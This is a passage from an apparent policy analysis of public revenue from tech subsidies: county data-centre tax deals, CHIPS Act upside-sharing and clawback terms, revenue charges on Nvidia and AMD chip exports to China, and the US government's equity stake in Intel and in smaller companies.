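The county has since created a reserve fund. The original proposal was to set aside more than $70 million, about 5% of what data centres now pay in a year. That could cover the shortfall from a bad forecast, but not a lasting decline in the industry. The county is also paying for a larger share of its roads, schools and other construction with tax revenue instead of borrowing. According to Loudoun Coalition's figures, local taxes will provide $1.25 billion of its latest six-year building programme, up from $903 million in the programme two years earlier, while borrowing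 rises by only 3%. This is a safer use of the money than hiring staff, because the county can build less if revenue falls.

Neighbouring Prince William County expects its tax revenue from business equipment to rise from $218 million to $334.7 million in fiscal 2027, then grow by only 2–4% a year, according to its *Revenues* (2026). The county raised the rate from $4.15 to $4.50, but that explains only about $18 million of the increase. Most of the rest presumably comes from new equipment in data centres.

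The county was free to raise the rate on existing data centres. Henrico County, Virginia, did the same in 2025, when it ended a special low rate by raising the tax on data-centre equipment from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100, the AI Now Institute reports. Haskell County can't do this under its agreement, but its $10 million minimum doesn't fall as servers age, so a delayed upgrade puts less of its revenue at risk.

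### Do local deals sell consent too cheaply?

Critics see these deals as a cheap way for a rich company to win over a small community. In Haskell County, the company pays for four deputies and a radio tower, and may avoid most of the tax on billions of dollars of equipment. The agreement states that the company would not build without the abatement, but contains no evidence of this. If the company would have built there anyway, the county is giving up tax it could have collected.

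The argument for a local deal is that it directs money to the community that bears the burden. People near a data centre live with its noise and traffic, and the county may need more deputies and better roads to serve the site. Tax paid to the state may never reach that community. West Virginia, for example, uses part of the property tax from large data centres to fund county governments around the state and reduce income tax, according to the West Virginia State Treasurer's Office.

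This is a good reason to pay the host county, but it doesn't justify a low price. A county deal also can't compensate everyone affected, because higher electricity bills or a shrinking aquifer can hurt people in the next county too. Some residents don't think money is adequate compensation. One retired teacher in Loudoun told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the data centres.

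A county where developers badly want to build, such as Loudoun, can charge ordinary tax, so it has little need to offer an abatement. Texas counties have a better reason to offer one, because in exchange they can get control over a project that the law would not otherwise give them. But Haskell County gave up all its ordinary tax on the site, except the debt portion, without getting any limit on the site's noise or its use of water and power.

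## Sharing profits and sales revenue

Haskell County's $10 million a year doesn't depend on how profitable its data centre is. The federal government has tried two arrangements that tie what it receives more closely to a company's results, without taking shares. Some chip makers that received CHIPS Act grants agreed to share part of any unexpectedly high cash flow with the government. In 2025, the government also began asking Nvidia and AMD for a percentage of the revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences.

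### Which grants included upside sharing

The first version of upside sharing appeared in the Department of Commerce's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, the February 2023 notice inviting companies to apply for grants. Applicants had to forecast each project's cash flow over the life of the plant, and the department expected a new fab to last at least 20 years. Officials used the forecast to help set the grant, usually 5–15% of capital spending. A company that received more than $150 million had to share cash flow above an agreed threshold, up to a total of 75% of its grant. Officials could waive the requirement in exceptional circumstances.

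The $150 million limit applied to each application, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the programme. Plants at the same location belonged in one application, so a company could not avoid the requirement by treating each building as a separate project.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Semiconductors* (2025) that 27 of the 40 projects with grants had upside-sharing terms by July 2025. These were mostly the large projects, with a median award of $825 million, compared with $40 million for the other 13.

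### How Intel's agreement worked

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) offered the company up to $7.865 billion for plants in four states and for training workers. Upside sharing covered the plants in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico but not Oregon. The calculation had four steps:

1. **Measure the cash flow.** Start with the project's revenue and subtract its operating costs, taxes and capital spending. Interest doesn't count, so Intel could not reduce its payments by borrowing more.
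2. **Wait for break-even.** Nothing is due until the project's total cash flow, counted from its first costs, reaches zero. By then the project has earned back what Intel spent on it.
3. **Compare the total with a threshold.** There are separate thresholds for the first three, six and nine fiscal years after the year of break-even. If the total is above the threshold, Intel pays a fixed percentage of the excess, minus what it has already paid.
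4. **Stop at the cap or after nine years.** The cap is 75% of the grant money paid for the project, not counting any money the government has already recovered.

Intel's percentages and thresholds are hidden in the public copy of the agreement. GAO found that the government's percentage across all 27 projects ranged from about 2% to 31%, with a median of 22%. The first threshold ranged from about $3 million to $29.2 billion, with a median of $7.7 billion.

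Suppose a company receives a $1 billion grant for a $10 billion fab and agrees to share 20% of the excess. The table shows what the company would owe if the two sides settled at the end of each period.

| Fiscal years after break-even | Threshold | Actual total | 20% of the excess | Already paid | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4 billion | $5 billion | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
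| 6 | $9 billion | $11 billion | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 9 | $15 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $400 million | $350 million |

The last payment would be $600 million without the cap, but the company pays only $350 million because that brings its total payments to the $750 million limit. It keeps all further gains. If the total had been only $15 billion after nine years, the company would owe nothing more, but it would not get back the $400 million it had already paid.

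The government would also wait a long time for this money. If the fab broke even eight years after the grant, the payments would arrive in years 11, 14 and 17. At a 4% discount rate, they would be worth about $425 million on the day of the grant, or 43% of the amount granted.

The definition of total cash flow in Intel's agreement has a drafting problem. Read literally, it restarts the count at the start of each fiscal year after the first. Officials would then compare one year's cash flow with a threshold that was presumably meant for several years, and Intel would be much less likely to owe anything. A government using similar terms should set a single starting date and attach a worked example to the contract.

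### Forecasts that suit the company

Upside sharing was mainly supposed to encourage accurate forecasts. A company otherwise has a reason to underestimate its profits so that it appears to need a larger grant. Under upside sharing, a low forecast can also lower the threshold above which the company must share its profits, so it may have to pay later.

Suppose a company expects its fab to earn $10 billion after break-even but forecasts $8 billion, which gets it an extra $200 million in grant money. If the fab earns $10 billion, the sharing threshold equals the forecast, and the government's share is 20%, the company later pays $400 million on the $2 billion excess. An honest forecast would have left it better off, unless the payment came so late that it was worth less than the extra grant. But if the threshold is $12 billion, the company pays nothing and keeps the extra $200 million.

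The actual agreements were closer to the second case. Commerce told GAO that it generally did not expect any sharing, because the thresholds were well above projected profits. The thresholds therefore did little to discourage modest underestimates, though a very large one could still trigger sharing.

A company may also have reasons to forecast too high. A high forecast can raise the threshold and makes the project look stronger on two of the department's selection criteria, commercial viability and financial strength. But it may also lead officials to decide that the company needs a smaller grant. Department of Commerce officials planned to check forecasts against market data and the past returns of similar plants. These checks should catch unusual assumptions, but there are few comparable plants for a new generation of chips.

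### Profits that move elsewhere

Once a plant is running, the company can try to move the plant's profits to a part of the business that doesn't have to share them. Intel both designs and makes chips, so one part of the company can sell to another at a price Intel sets. In the example above, if the fab charged $600 million a year less for internal sales, its nine-year total would fall by $5.4 billion. It would then miss all three thresholds and owe nothing, while the company as a whole earned the same profit. Charging more of the head office's costs to the fab would have a similar effect.

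The agreement protects against this in several ways. Intel must have an outside accounting firm certify the calculation each year and report on the quality of the project's earnings. Intel must also tell the government if it changes how it allocates costs, and the two sides must then try to adjust the payment. It cannot change its accounting policies or corporate form in a way that could materially reduce what the government is owed.

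Officials can inspect Intel's books and sites, and so can the department's inspector general and the head of GAO. If Intel materially breaches these audit rights, the department can demand back some or all of the grant. This power is stronger than Haskell County's, but it doesn't determine a fair internal price. Intel also chooses the accounting firm and may withhold sensitive information such as its manufacturing recipes.

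A simpler contract could set internal prices by a formula, such as matching the price outside customers pay for similar chips. The government could also take its share from the whole company's profits, which internal prices don't affect, but it would then share in gains and losses unrelated to the plant it supported.

### Getting grant money back

The 2024 agreement also let the government claw back grant money if Intel broke its commitments:

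| What happens | What the government can recover |
|---|---|
| Intel misses the final deadline for completing a project | Up to the full grant paid for that project, but no more than 20% if it is likely to finish within another year |
| Intel stops using a plant for chipmaking within five years of completing it | Some or all of the project's grant |
| Intel sells equipment bought with grant money and doesn't reinvest the proceeds within 180 days | The proceeds of the sale |
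| Intel abandons a project or gives materially false information | Some or all of the grant concerned |
| Intel breaks the limits on expanding chipmaking or sharing technology in countries such as China | An amount set by separate national-security rules |

The terms for late projects are better designed than Haskell County's all-or-nothing clawback because they let officials penalize a small delay without cancelling the whole deal. If Intel had received the full $1.5 billion for its Ohio plant and expected to finish ten months late, the government could have recovered at most $300 million. Officials could also consider the reason for the delay, such as a downturn in the chip market.

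The definition of abandonment is also fairly strict. A site counts as abandoned if all work there stops for 180 days in a row, whereas Ohio lets a data centre close for up to 18 months without breaching its tax agreement.

Clawbacks are still a last resort. According to GAO, Commerce noted in its documents that recovering money from a failed project and investing it in another would take more time and money. A bankrupt company may also be unable to repay. Intel's agreement makes the whole grant repayable at once if the company goes bankrupt, but the government would still have to compete with other creditors.

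Paying in stages protects the government better. Commerce generally makes each payment only after a company reaches a milestone, such as installing equipment or starting production. A company that misses a milestone's due date loses that payment. By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Intel had received all of its $7.865 billion, so Commerce still held about 78% of the money it had awarded to other companies.

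These companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates, and 125 were still in progress. But Commerce can change the dates. One company now expects to finish two projects two years later than planned, and Commerce extended the clawback deadlines too. In return, the company had agreed to add a project elsewhere that it could open sooner.

### What remains of these terms

Most of the upside-sharing terms still seem to be in force. GAO reported that by April 2026 Commerce had removed them from two projects and revised them for a third. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would drop the company's profit-sharing and clawback terms in connection with a deal for shares. Upside sharing had covered five Intel projects by GAO's count. If all five have lost the terms, between 20 and 22 of the original 27 projects still have them, depending on how many of the two projects from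 which Commerce removed the terms were Intel's.

GAO's reports mention no payments under these agreements, and it is very unlikely that any company has owed one. By July 2025, Commerce had certified only one project as complete. If the other agreements resemble Intel's, a project must earn back its full cost and then pass its threshold before the company owes anything. A government that needs money in the next few years should not rely on this kind of term.

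Upside sharing may therefore have protected taxpayers mainly by making companies more careful with their forecasts. No one has measured whether it did. To find out, researchers could compare forecasts with later results for projects just above and below the $150 million threshold. However, some companies might have kept their requests below the threshold to avoid sharing.

### A share of chip sales to China

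The arrangement with Nvidia and AMD began in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed this AI chip to stay within earlier export limits. In August, President Trump confirmed that the government would license sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for 15% of the revenue. He said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%.

The legal form was vague. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. The company also warned that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation. No public agreement set out definitions, payment dates and audit rights, as Intel's did.

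On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the computing performance of the H20, by the measure used in American export rules. Nvidia's newest chips still could not be sold to China.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of generally refusing them. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips before export. A company also could not ship more than half as many chips to China as it sold to American customers.

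Trump then imposed a 25% tariff on these chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China had to enter the United States for testing, which made them subject to the tariff. Chips for American data centres were exempt. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this arrangement let the government collect the money on an import.

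A tariff has clearer rules than the August arrangement, and customs officers already know how to collect one. But it applies to the chip's value when it enters the country, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia declared a value of $20,000 for a chip that it sold for $25,000, a 25% tariff would raise $5,000, or 20% of the sale price.

Early sales were small, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chips. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. A 15% share of both would be about $66 million. In late February 2026, Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China. Each $10 billion of chips sold would bring in $2.5 billion from the tariff, but sales would have to grow enormously for the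 tariff to matter to the federal budget.

### Profit or revenue?

Profit sharing and revenue sharing divide the risk differently. For example, a company with $10 billion of sales might pay either 20% of its profit or 25% of its revenue.

| Company's costs | Profit before payment | Payment under the profit share | Payment under the revenue share | Profit after the revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
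| $4 billion | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | $400 million | $2.5 billion | −$500 million |
| $11 billion | −$1 billion | $0 | $2.5 billion | −$3.5 billion |

A profit share takes nothing from a project that loses money, so it is less likely than a revenue share to stop a company from building. That makes it a better fit for a fab, which costs billions of dollars before it sells a chip. Upside sharing under the CHIPS Act is even less burdensome, because the company keeps all its profit up to a set threshold.

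A revenue share is easier to collect than a profit share. Officials don't need a 20-year forecast, and the company cannot reduce its payment by moving costs from one division to another. It can still try to reduce the revenue that counts, for instance by selling the chips at a low price and charging separately for software or support. To prevent this, the government could count the revenue from everything sold with the chips.

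An exporter is also less likely to lose money than the owner of a new fab. Nvidia has already designed the H200 and can refuse any order that would be unprofitable after the payment. Its margins are large enough to absorb a 25% charge, but a company selling chips at a 10% margin would have to raise its prices or give up the sale. To keep $100 after giving the government 25% of the revenue, a seller has to charge about $133. Chinese customers may therefore bear part of the cost, particularly if they have no good alternative.

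In a September 2025 announcement of research funding, Commerce warned companies that they may have to pay royalties or share revenue in other ways, according to GAO. Revenue sharing could suit research better than a share of one plant's profits, because a discovery may earn money in many products and places. But royalties on a product with thin margins could discourage a company from bringing it to market.

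### Selling permission

Many critics objected to the Nvidia and AMD arrangement because export controls are supposed to protect national security. A payment doesn't make a chip that would help China's military any less dangerous, and a company should not have to pay for permission to sell a safe one. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned that the arrangement would give the government an incentive to grant licences for technology that improves China's AI.

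The administration replied that it was allowing only older chips. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling such chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On this view, a ban would mainly help Chinese chip makers such as Huawei by giving them the whole market, and the payment would give taxpayers a share of the revenue from sales that were already in the national interest.

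That is a serious argument for granting the licences, but it only weakly supports charging for them. If the aim is to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei, a charge that raises the price of American chips works against that aim. The claim that the chips are obsolete is also much harder to defend for the H200 than for the H20.

A charge could make sense if each sale carried a small risk and the government wanted fewer sales, much as a tax can reduce pollution. But neither the 15% nor the 25% charge came from a published estimate of that risk. The January rule's limit on shipments restricts China's supply more directly, and it would work just as well if the government collected no money.

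## Taking shares in chip companies

In August 2025 Intel exchanged most of what remained of its grant agreement, including the profit-sharing terms, for a deal that made the government a shareholder. Unlike upside sharing, shares have no cap on returns, but they can also become worthless. Intel's share price rose to almost seven times what the government had paid, then fell by more than half. The Commerce Department has since signed non-binding letters of intent for stakes in more than a dozen smaller companies.

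### What Intel and the government agreed

Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares for $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 a share, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025). All of the money came from awards Intel had already won. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of its factory grants, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme under which Intel makes secure chips for the Defense Department. A shareholder is challenging the deal in court, and a hearing is due on 10 December 2026, according to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026).

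| | Factory grants | Secure Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Money for Intel | $5.695 billion | $3.175 billion |
| Shares for the government | 274.6 million | 158.7 million |
| Price per share | $20.74 | $20.00 |
| When the government gets the shares | When it pays the money | In stages, as Intel earns each payment |

The government bought its Intel shares below the market price at the time, so the deal diluted Intel's other shareholders. Nvidia later bought Intel shares at $23.28 each, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). At that price, the government would have received about 52 million fewer shares for the same money.

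Intel holds the 158.7 million Secure Enclave shares in escrow, setting them aside for the government and releasing one for every $20 it receives under the programme. The government can't vote or sell a share until Intel releases it.

If some of the shares are still in escrow when the payment period ends, the government gets half of them for free and Intel cancels the rest. This applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, so the government can gain more by not paying. If Intel's shares trade at $25, for example, the government gains $5 by paying $20 for an escrowed share, but $12.50 by never paying and getting half a share for free. Paying is the better deal only when the share price is above $40. The government probably won't hold money back for this reason, because it has promised to pay if Intel meets the programme's conditions and it wants the chips. A better contract would give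 it free shares only if Intel was at fault.

The escrow has also distorted Intel's accounts. Intel (2026) recorded a loss of $13.6 billion on the escrowed shares in the first half of the year, because it had promised to hand them over for $20 each and their market price had risen far above that. The loss involved no cash, but it was the main reason for Intel's net loss of $11 billion in the second quarter. The $13.6 billion equals about $86 for each of the 158.7 million shares, so most of them were probably still in escrow that spring.

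The government also received warrants to buy 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel comes to own less than 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. The warrants expire in 2030, five years after the deal closed.

The warrants are a penalty for selling control of the foundry. If Intel sold control while its shares were at $60, the government could buy $14.4 billion of shares for $4.8 billion, largely at the expense of other shareholders. But there would be no penalty at a share price of $20 or less, when Intel would be most likely to consider a sale. The warrants also don't stop Intel from closing plants or cancelling new ones.

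According to Intel's announcement, the government has no board seat and no right to private information about the company. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It can vote as it likes when a proposal would break the share agreement, make it materially harder for Intel to honour the agreement, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the federal government. The last exception is broad, and officials might argue that it covers a merger they oppose.

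Although the stake is passive, it strengthens the board against other shareholders. If the government has 8% of the votes and casts them with the board, a proposal the board opposes needs more than 54% of the other votes to win a majority.

The government could not sell any of its Intel shares for a year after the deal closed. It can now sell them only through broad public offerings or auctions, so it can't sell a large block privately to a single buyer. Intel must help with an underwritten offering (one that banks organise) only if it covers at least 15% of all the shares and warrants in the deal, or about 101 million shares, and it need not help with more than two in any 12 months. The government may also borrow against its shares.

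The government's equity deal with Intel ended the company's duties under its 2024 grant agreement "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law", except those for Secure Enclave. Duties that Congress wrote into the CHIPS Act itself presumably survive. The deal also removed the clawbacks and profit sharing attached to the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

This was the government's largest concession. If Intel cancelled its Ohio plant, the government would apparently have no contractual right to recover the grant. As a shareholder, the government might also profit if investors approved of the cancellation.

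### The stake's value since signing

The table shows the value of all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow.

| Date | Share price | Value | Gain over the price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (price paid) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion | – |
| 24 April 2026 | About $83 | $36 billion | $27 billion |
| 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | $61 billion | $52 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24 billion | $16 billion |
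| 4 December 2026, midday | $59.70 | $26 billion | $17 billion |

The April value comes from Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), the June and November values from Phillips, and the December price from International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026).

The government's gain on its Intel stake peaked at about $52 billion in June, but the government could not have collected it then, because the one-year ban on sales lasted until late August. Phillips reports that President Trump gave a higher figure in July, saying, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." By early November, the stake had lost about $37 billion of its peak value. Intel's shares fell 29% on 30 October alone, after the company published a weak forecast.

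These figures also overstate what the government owns outright. On 4 December the 274.6 million shares outside the original escrow were worth about $16.4 billion. The other $9.5 billion was the value of shares that the government either had paid for under Secure Enclave or still had to pay for. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the shares bring in no cash until the government sells some or Intel resumes the dividend.

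The government's percentage of Intel has also fallen. Its shares were equivalent to 9.9% of the company when Intel announced the deal, and about 8.6% of the 5.04 billion shares outstanding in June 2026. This isn't necessarily a loss, because when a company sells new shares at a fair price, existing shareholders own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

### Two ways to measure the return

The government's gain depends on what would have happened without the deal. Compared with spending nothing, it gained $17 billion, because it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for shares that were worth $25.9 billion on 4 December. If we also count the earlier $2.2 billion grant, which the government no longer has any right to have repaid, the gain is about $14.8 billion.

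The other comparison is with the grants the government had already promised. If Intel had met all the grant conditions, it would have received the same $8.9 billion and the government would have had no shares. By this measure, the whole $25.9 billion is a gain, minus the value of the profit-sharing terms the government gave up. Those terms would probably have paid nothing, and the 75% cap limited them to $5.9 billion. Even at that maximum, the government would be about $20 billion better off with the shares.

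But Intel might not have met all its conditions. The deal released $5.7 billion of factory grants without waiting for the remaining milestones, so the government might not otherwise have paid some of that money. The table shows how the gain changes, before subtracting any lost profit share.

| What would have happened without the deal | Extra spending caused by the deal | Gain at $59.70 a share |
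|---|---|---|
| Intel earns all the promised money | None | $25.9 billion |
| Intel earns half the remaining factory grants and all the Secure Enclave money | $2.8 billion | $23.0 billion |
| Intel earns nothing more | $8.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

The right way to judge the decision to convert existing grants into shares is to compare it with leaving them as grants. The deal then looks good at almost any share price, because the government had already committed most of the money. A government planning new support has not yet promised anything, so it should compare buying shares with spending nothing. On that measure, the Intel shares would show a loss at any price below $20.47.

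Neither calculation includes the value of the factories, which were the purpose of the grants. If the deal made Intel less likely to build them, the government could gain on its shares but undermine its original policy.

### Did the stake cause Intel's recovery?

A rise in Intel's share price shows that the government has made a good investment so far, but not that the investment made Intel more successful. An investor who buys shares in a company just before demand for its products surges will profit even if the company didn't need the money.

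Demand did surge, with Intel's data-centre and AI revenue 78% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Shares in Intel and the chip designers Arm and Marvell all reached record prices in June, then fell by 60% at Intel and Arm and 55% at Marvell. The government owned no part of Arm or Marvell under these deals, so a boom and slump across the industry probably explains much of the rise and fall in Intel's shares.

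Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank also invested in Intel, and the company was cutting costs, Manufacturing Dive reported. Its workforce, excluding subsidiaries, fell from 96,400 in June 2025 to 77,600 a year later.

The deal may still have helped. Intel got the money for its factories sooner and without further conditions, and customers may have been more willing to rely on a company with government backing. Tesla is reportedly discussing having Intel make its AI chips, though neither company has confirmed this. But compared with the grants Intel might have earned anyway, the government's money added only modestly to its finances.

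Investment in factories would be a better test of the policy than the share price. Intel's cash spending on property, plant and equipment fell from $10.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The deal may not have caused the drop, because Intel was already restructuring, and the company says it is now spending more on equipment and factory space. But the drop shows that a share price can rise while construction slows. Researchers could compare what Intel builds in each state with the schedule in its 2024 grant agreement and with the progress of companies that kept their grants.

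### Stakes in smaller companies

Of the deals in the table, only Intel's has clearly closed, and even there some of the shares were in escrow.

| Announced | Recipients | Money | Government's stake | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Intel | $8.87 billion | 433.3 million shares, 9.9% at announcement | Closed, with some shares placed in escrow |
| December 2025 | xLight | $150 million | $150 million of equity | Announced |
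| May 2026 | Nine quantum companies | $2.013 billion | Minority stakes, sizes under negotiation in May | Letters of intent |
| July 2026 | Seven semiconductor companies | Up to $874 million | Minority stakes, sizes not announced | Letters of intent |
| October 2026 | Four companies in power chips and materials | Up to $389 million | None reported | Letters of intent |

Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* that the administration moved to take a stake in xLight, a start-up developing laser technology, in exchange for federal incentives.

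Quantum computers use quantum physics to tackle certain problems that ordinary computers can't solve efficiently. Two of the recipients in the quantum deals are foundries and seven build quantum computers, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026). Manufacturing Dive reports that IBM would get $1 billion for a new foundry subsidiary and GlobalFoundries, a contract chip maker, would get $375 million.

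That leaves about $638 million for the other seven: Atom Computing, Diraq, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti. Particle News' *US Pledges $2 Billion to Nine Quantum Firms for Minority Equity Stakes* reports awards of roughly $100 million each for D-Wave, Rigetti and Infleqtion and $38 million for Diraq, which would leave about $300 million for the remaining three.

Reports differ on which companies have to give up shares. Manufacturing Dive reports that the government will take a stake in each of the seven quantum computing companies, while The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn* says all recipients, which would include IBM and GlobalFoundries, must provide one.

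In July the equity condition covered all seven companies. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million for optical links built into chip packages, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory. The other five are Multibeam ($140 million), Extropic ($75 million), Thintronics ($50 million), Obsidia ($34 million) and Aeluma ($30 million), according to TMTPost's *美国将向7家科技公司提供8.74亿美元研发资金，并取得其少数股权*. Officials still had to investigate the companies' finances and approve the awards, and the final contracts will set the amounts.

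The October letters offer $175 million to Helion and $85 million to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, both fusion energy companies. They also offer $73 million to Vertical Semiconductor and $56 million to the materials supplier Sibelco. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) does not mention an equity condition. If there is none, Commerce has not applied the policy to every award.

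Shares suit young companies better than a capped share of profits does, because the gains from a few big successes may have to cover the losses from many failures. Suppose the government invests $100 million in each of ten start-ups. Eight stakes become worthless, one doubles in value and one grows tenfold. The shares are then worth $1.2 billion, $200 million more than the government spent. If it had instead made grants in return for a share of profits capped at 75% of each grant, the two successes could have returned at most $150 million.

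The administration has also reportedly considered taking a stake in Nvidia. That deal would be very different from Intel's, because Nvidia is highly profitable and has no CHIPS Act factory grant to convert. If the government bought shares at the market price, it would be making an ordinary investment that would change little about what Nvidia builds. If it instead demanded shares in return for export licences, it would be charging for permission, as it did with the 15% revenue share, but the charge would no longer depend on how many chips Nvidia sold to China.

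### Setting the price

If the government pays the full market price for shares, it gives the company no subsidy. Such a purchase may be enough for a sound company that private investors won't finance, but it won't persuade a company to build an unprofitable plant.

Suppose a fab costs $10 billion and would be worth $9 billion to the company that builds it. A $1.5 billion grant that depends on construction turns a $1 billion loss into a $500 million gain, so the company builds. If the government instead pays $1.5 billion for shares worth $1.5 billion and doesn't require construction, the company can keep the money and avoid the $1 billion loss.

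The government could do better by keeping the $1.5 billion grant and its milestones and asking for $300 million of shares in return. The company would still gain $200 million by building, and the government would recover part of a grant that was larger than necessary. In tax terms, the shares should take only economic rent. Intel's deal, by contrast, added shares but removed most of the milestones.

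When a government converts an existing grant into shares, companies may also come to expect the same of later grants. Intel warned investors that other governments might now try to convert their grants too. A company that expects this will value a promised grant less when it decides where to build, so the government may have to offer more to get the same plant. Stating the equity condition before companies apply is safer, and Commerce could do this in future rounds.

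For a private company, the two sides also have to agree on what the business is worth. If the government invests M in a company worth V before the investment, its fair share is M/(V + M). An investment of $100 million should buy 20% of a company worth $400 million, but only 5% of one worth $1.9 billion. The percentage alone is therefore not enough to judge the smaller deals. Commerce should also publish the valuation and say how much of the money is a grant and how much is payment for shares.

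### Votes and information

To stay out of a company's decisions, a government could agree to cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, rather than always supporting the board. Its votes would then never change the result. A proposal that the board opposed but that won 51% of the other votes would pass, whereas under Intel's agreement the government's votes could defeat it. The contract could still reserve a few decisions for the government, such as moving a subsidised plant abroad, but it should list them precisely.

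Passive ownership is riskier in a private company. Intel has public quarterly accounts and a market price for its shares, but a start-up may have neither. The government would need regular accounts, notice of major transactions and protection against the company selling new shares to insiders cheaply. If a company doubled its number of shares that way, a 10% stake would shrink to 5% and the company would have received little in return.

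### The parent or the project

The government owns part of Intel as a whole, so Intel can't reduce the government's return by moving profit between divisions. However, the return also depends on businesses unrelated to the subsidised plants. Both points also apply to a share of company-wide profits.

When the government takes a stake in a single project instead of the parent company, its return depends more on the work it funded. IBM's award goes to Anderon, a separate quantum chip foundry in Albany, New York, according to Optics & Photonics News' *US Commerce Department Announces US$2 Billion in CHIPS Quantum Awards*. The value of a stake in Anderon would depend almost entirely on the foundry's results, while a $1 billion stake in a parent company worth $200 billion would be about 0.5% of the company and would barely reflect them.

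IBM also plans to put $1 billion into Anderon. If the shares were divided by cash contributions alone, each side would get half, and the government would not have the minority stake it says it wants. The contract would therefore have to credit IBM for other contributions, such as its technology and staff, or treat some of the federal money as a grant. A larger credit would reduce the public's share, so an independent valuation would be useful.

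If IBM became Anderon's main customer, the government would need the same protection against artificially low internal prices as it does under a profit share.

### Escrow and exit

Paying in stages protects the government only if each payment depends on work it wants done. Intel's Secure Enclave shares work this way, with the government paying and receiving shares as Intel performs. The government could have done the same with the factory grants, paying part of the money and receiving part of the shares each time a plant reached a milestone. Intel would have had to wait for its money, but the government would have kept its influence over construction.

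Agreeing on how to sell shares is also easier before anyone knows whether they will rise. Intel's agreement limits when and how the government can sell but sets no deadline for selling. Officials therefore have to choose when to sell. Critics may accuse them of wasting public money if they sell after a fall, and officials may miss further gains if they sell after a rise. They also have more influence over Intel's prospects than ordinary investors do, which creates a conflict of interest.

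A published schedule would reduce these problems. For example, the government could sell a quarter of its shares every six months after the first year, unless an independent trustee found a good reason to wait. Each sale would involve about 108 million shares, which would fit Intel's limits on underwritten offerings, provided Intel had released the escrowed shares in time. At $59.70 a share, each sale would raise about $6.5 billion. The schedule wouldn't guarantee a high price, and traders might push the price down before a sale, but the result would depend less on officials' timing.

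The government may find no buyers for its stake in a start-up, even if the company succeeds. The contract could therefore let the government sell on the same terms whenever the founders or main investors sell, and require the company to buy back the shares after ten years if it can afford to.

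## Whether the law allows these bargains

When Intel signed its share agreement, it warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". A federal official planning a similar bargain has to check that a law authorises it, that the company is free to refuse, and that the payment is not a tax the Constitution forbids. States and counties face different limits, many of them in state constitutions.

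### Authority to take shares

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department is to provide "Federal financial assistance" that encourages investment in chip plants and equipment, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The Act does not mention shares. The dispute is about two general powers in section 4659 of Title 15. The department may enter into grants, contracts and "other transactions" on terms the Secretary considers appropriate, and it may require companies to make payments to it "as a condition for receiving support".

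The Justice Department, which is defending Commerce in court, argues that the act expressly allows the Intel deal, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). On this reading, shares are a kind of payment, or at least a term the Secretary may consider appropriate. "Other transactions" are agreements outside the standard rules for grants and contracts, and Congress generally allows them so that agencies can agree to unusual terms.

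Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, rejected this reading in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling it "an implausible expansion" of a clause that only allows for certain payments (Lofgren, 2026). The next part of section 4659 supports her view, because it requires the department to credit "any funds received" from such payments to the account that supplied the support. That works for cash, but it can't credit 433 million shares to an account until it sells them. Congress has also been explicit when it wanted the government to take shares. The 2008 bank rescue law required the Treasury to take warrants from many of the companies it helped, and a 2020 law allowed it to take shares or warrants from airlines.

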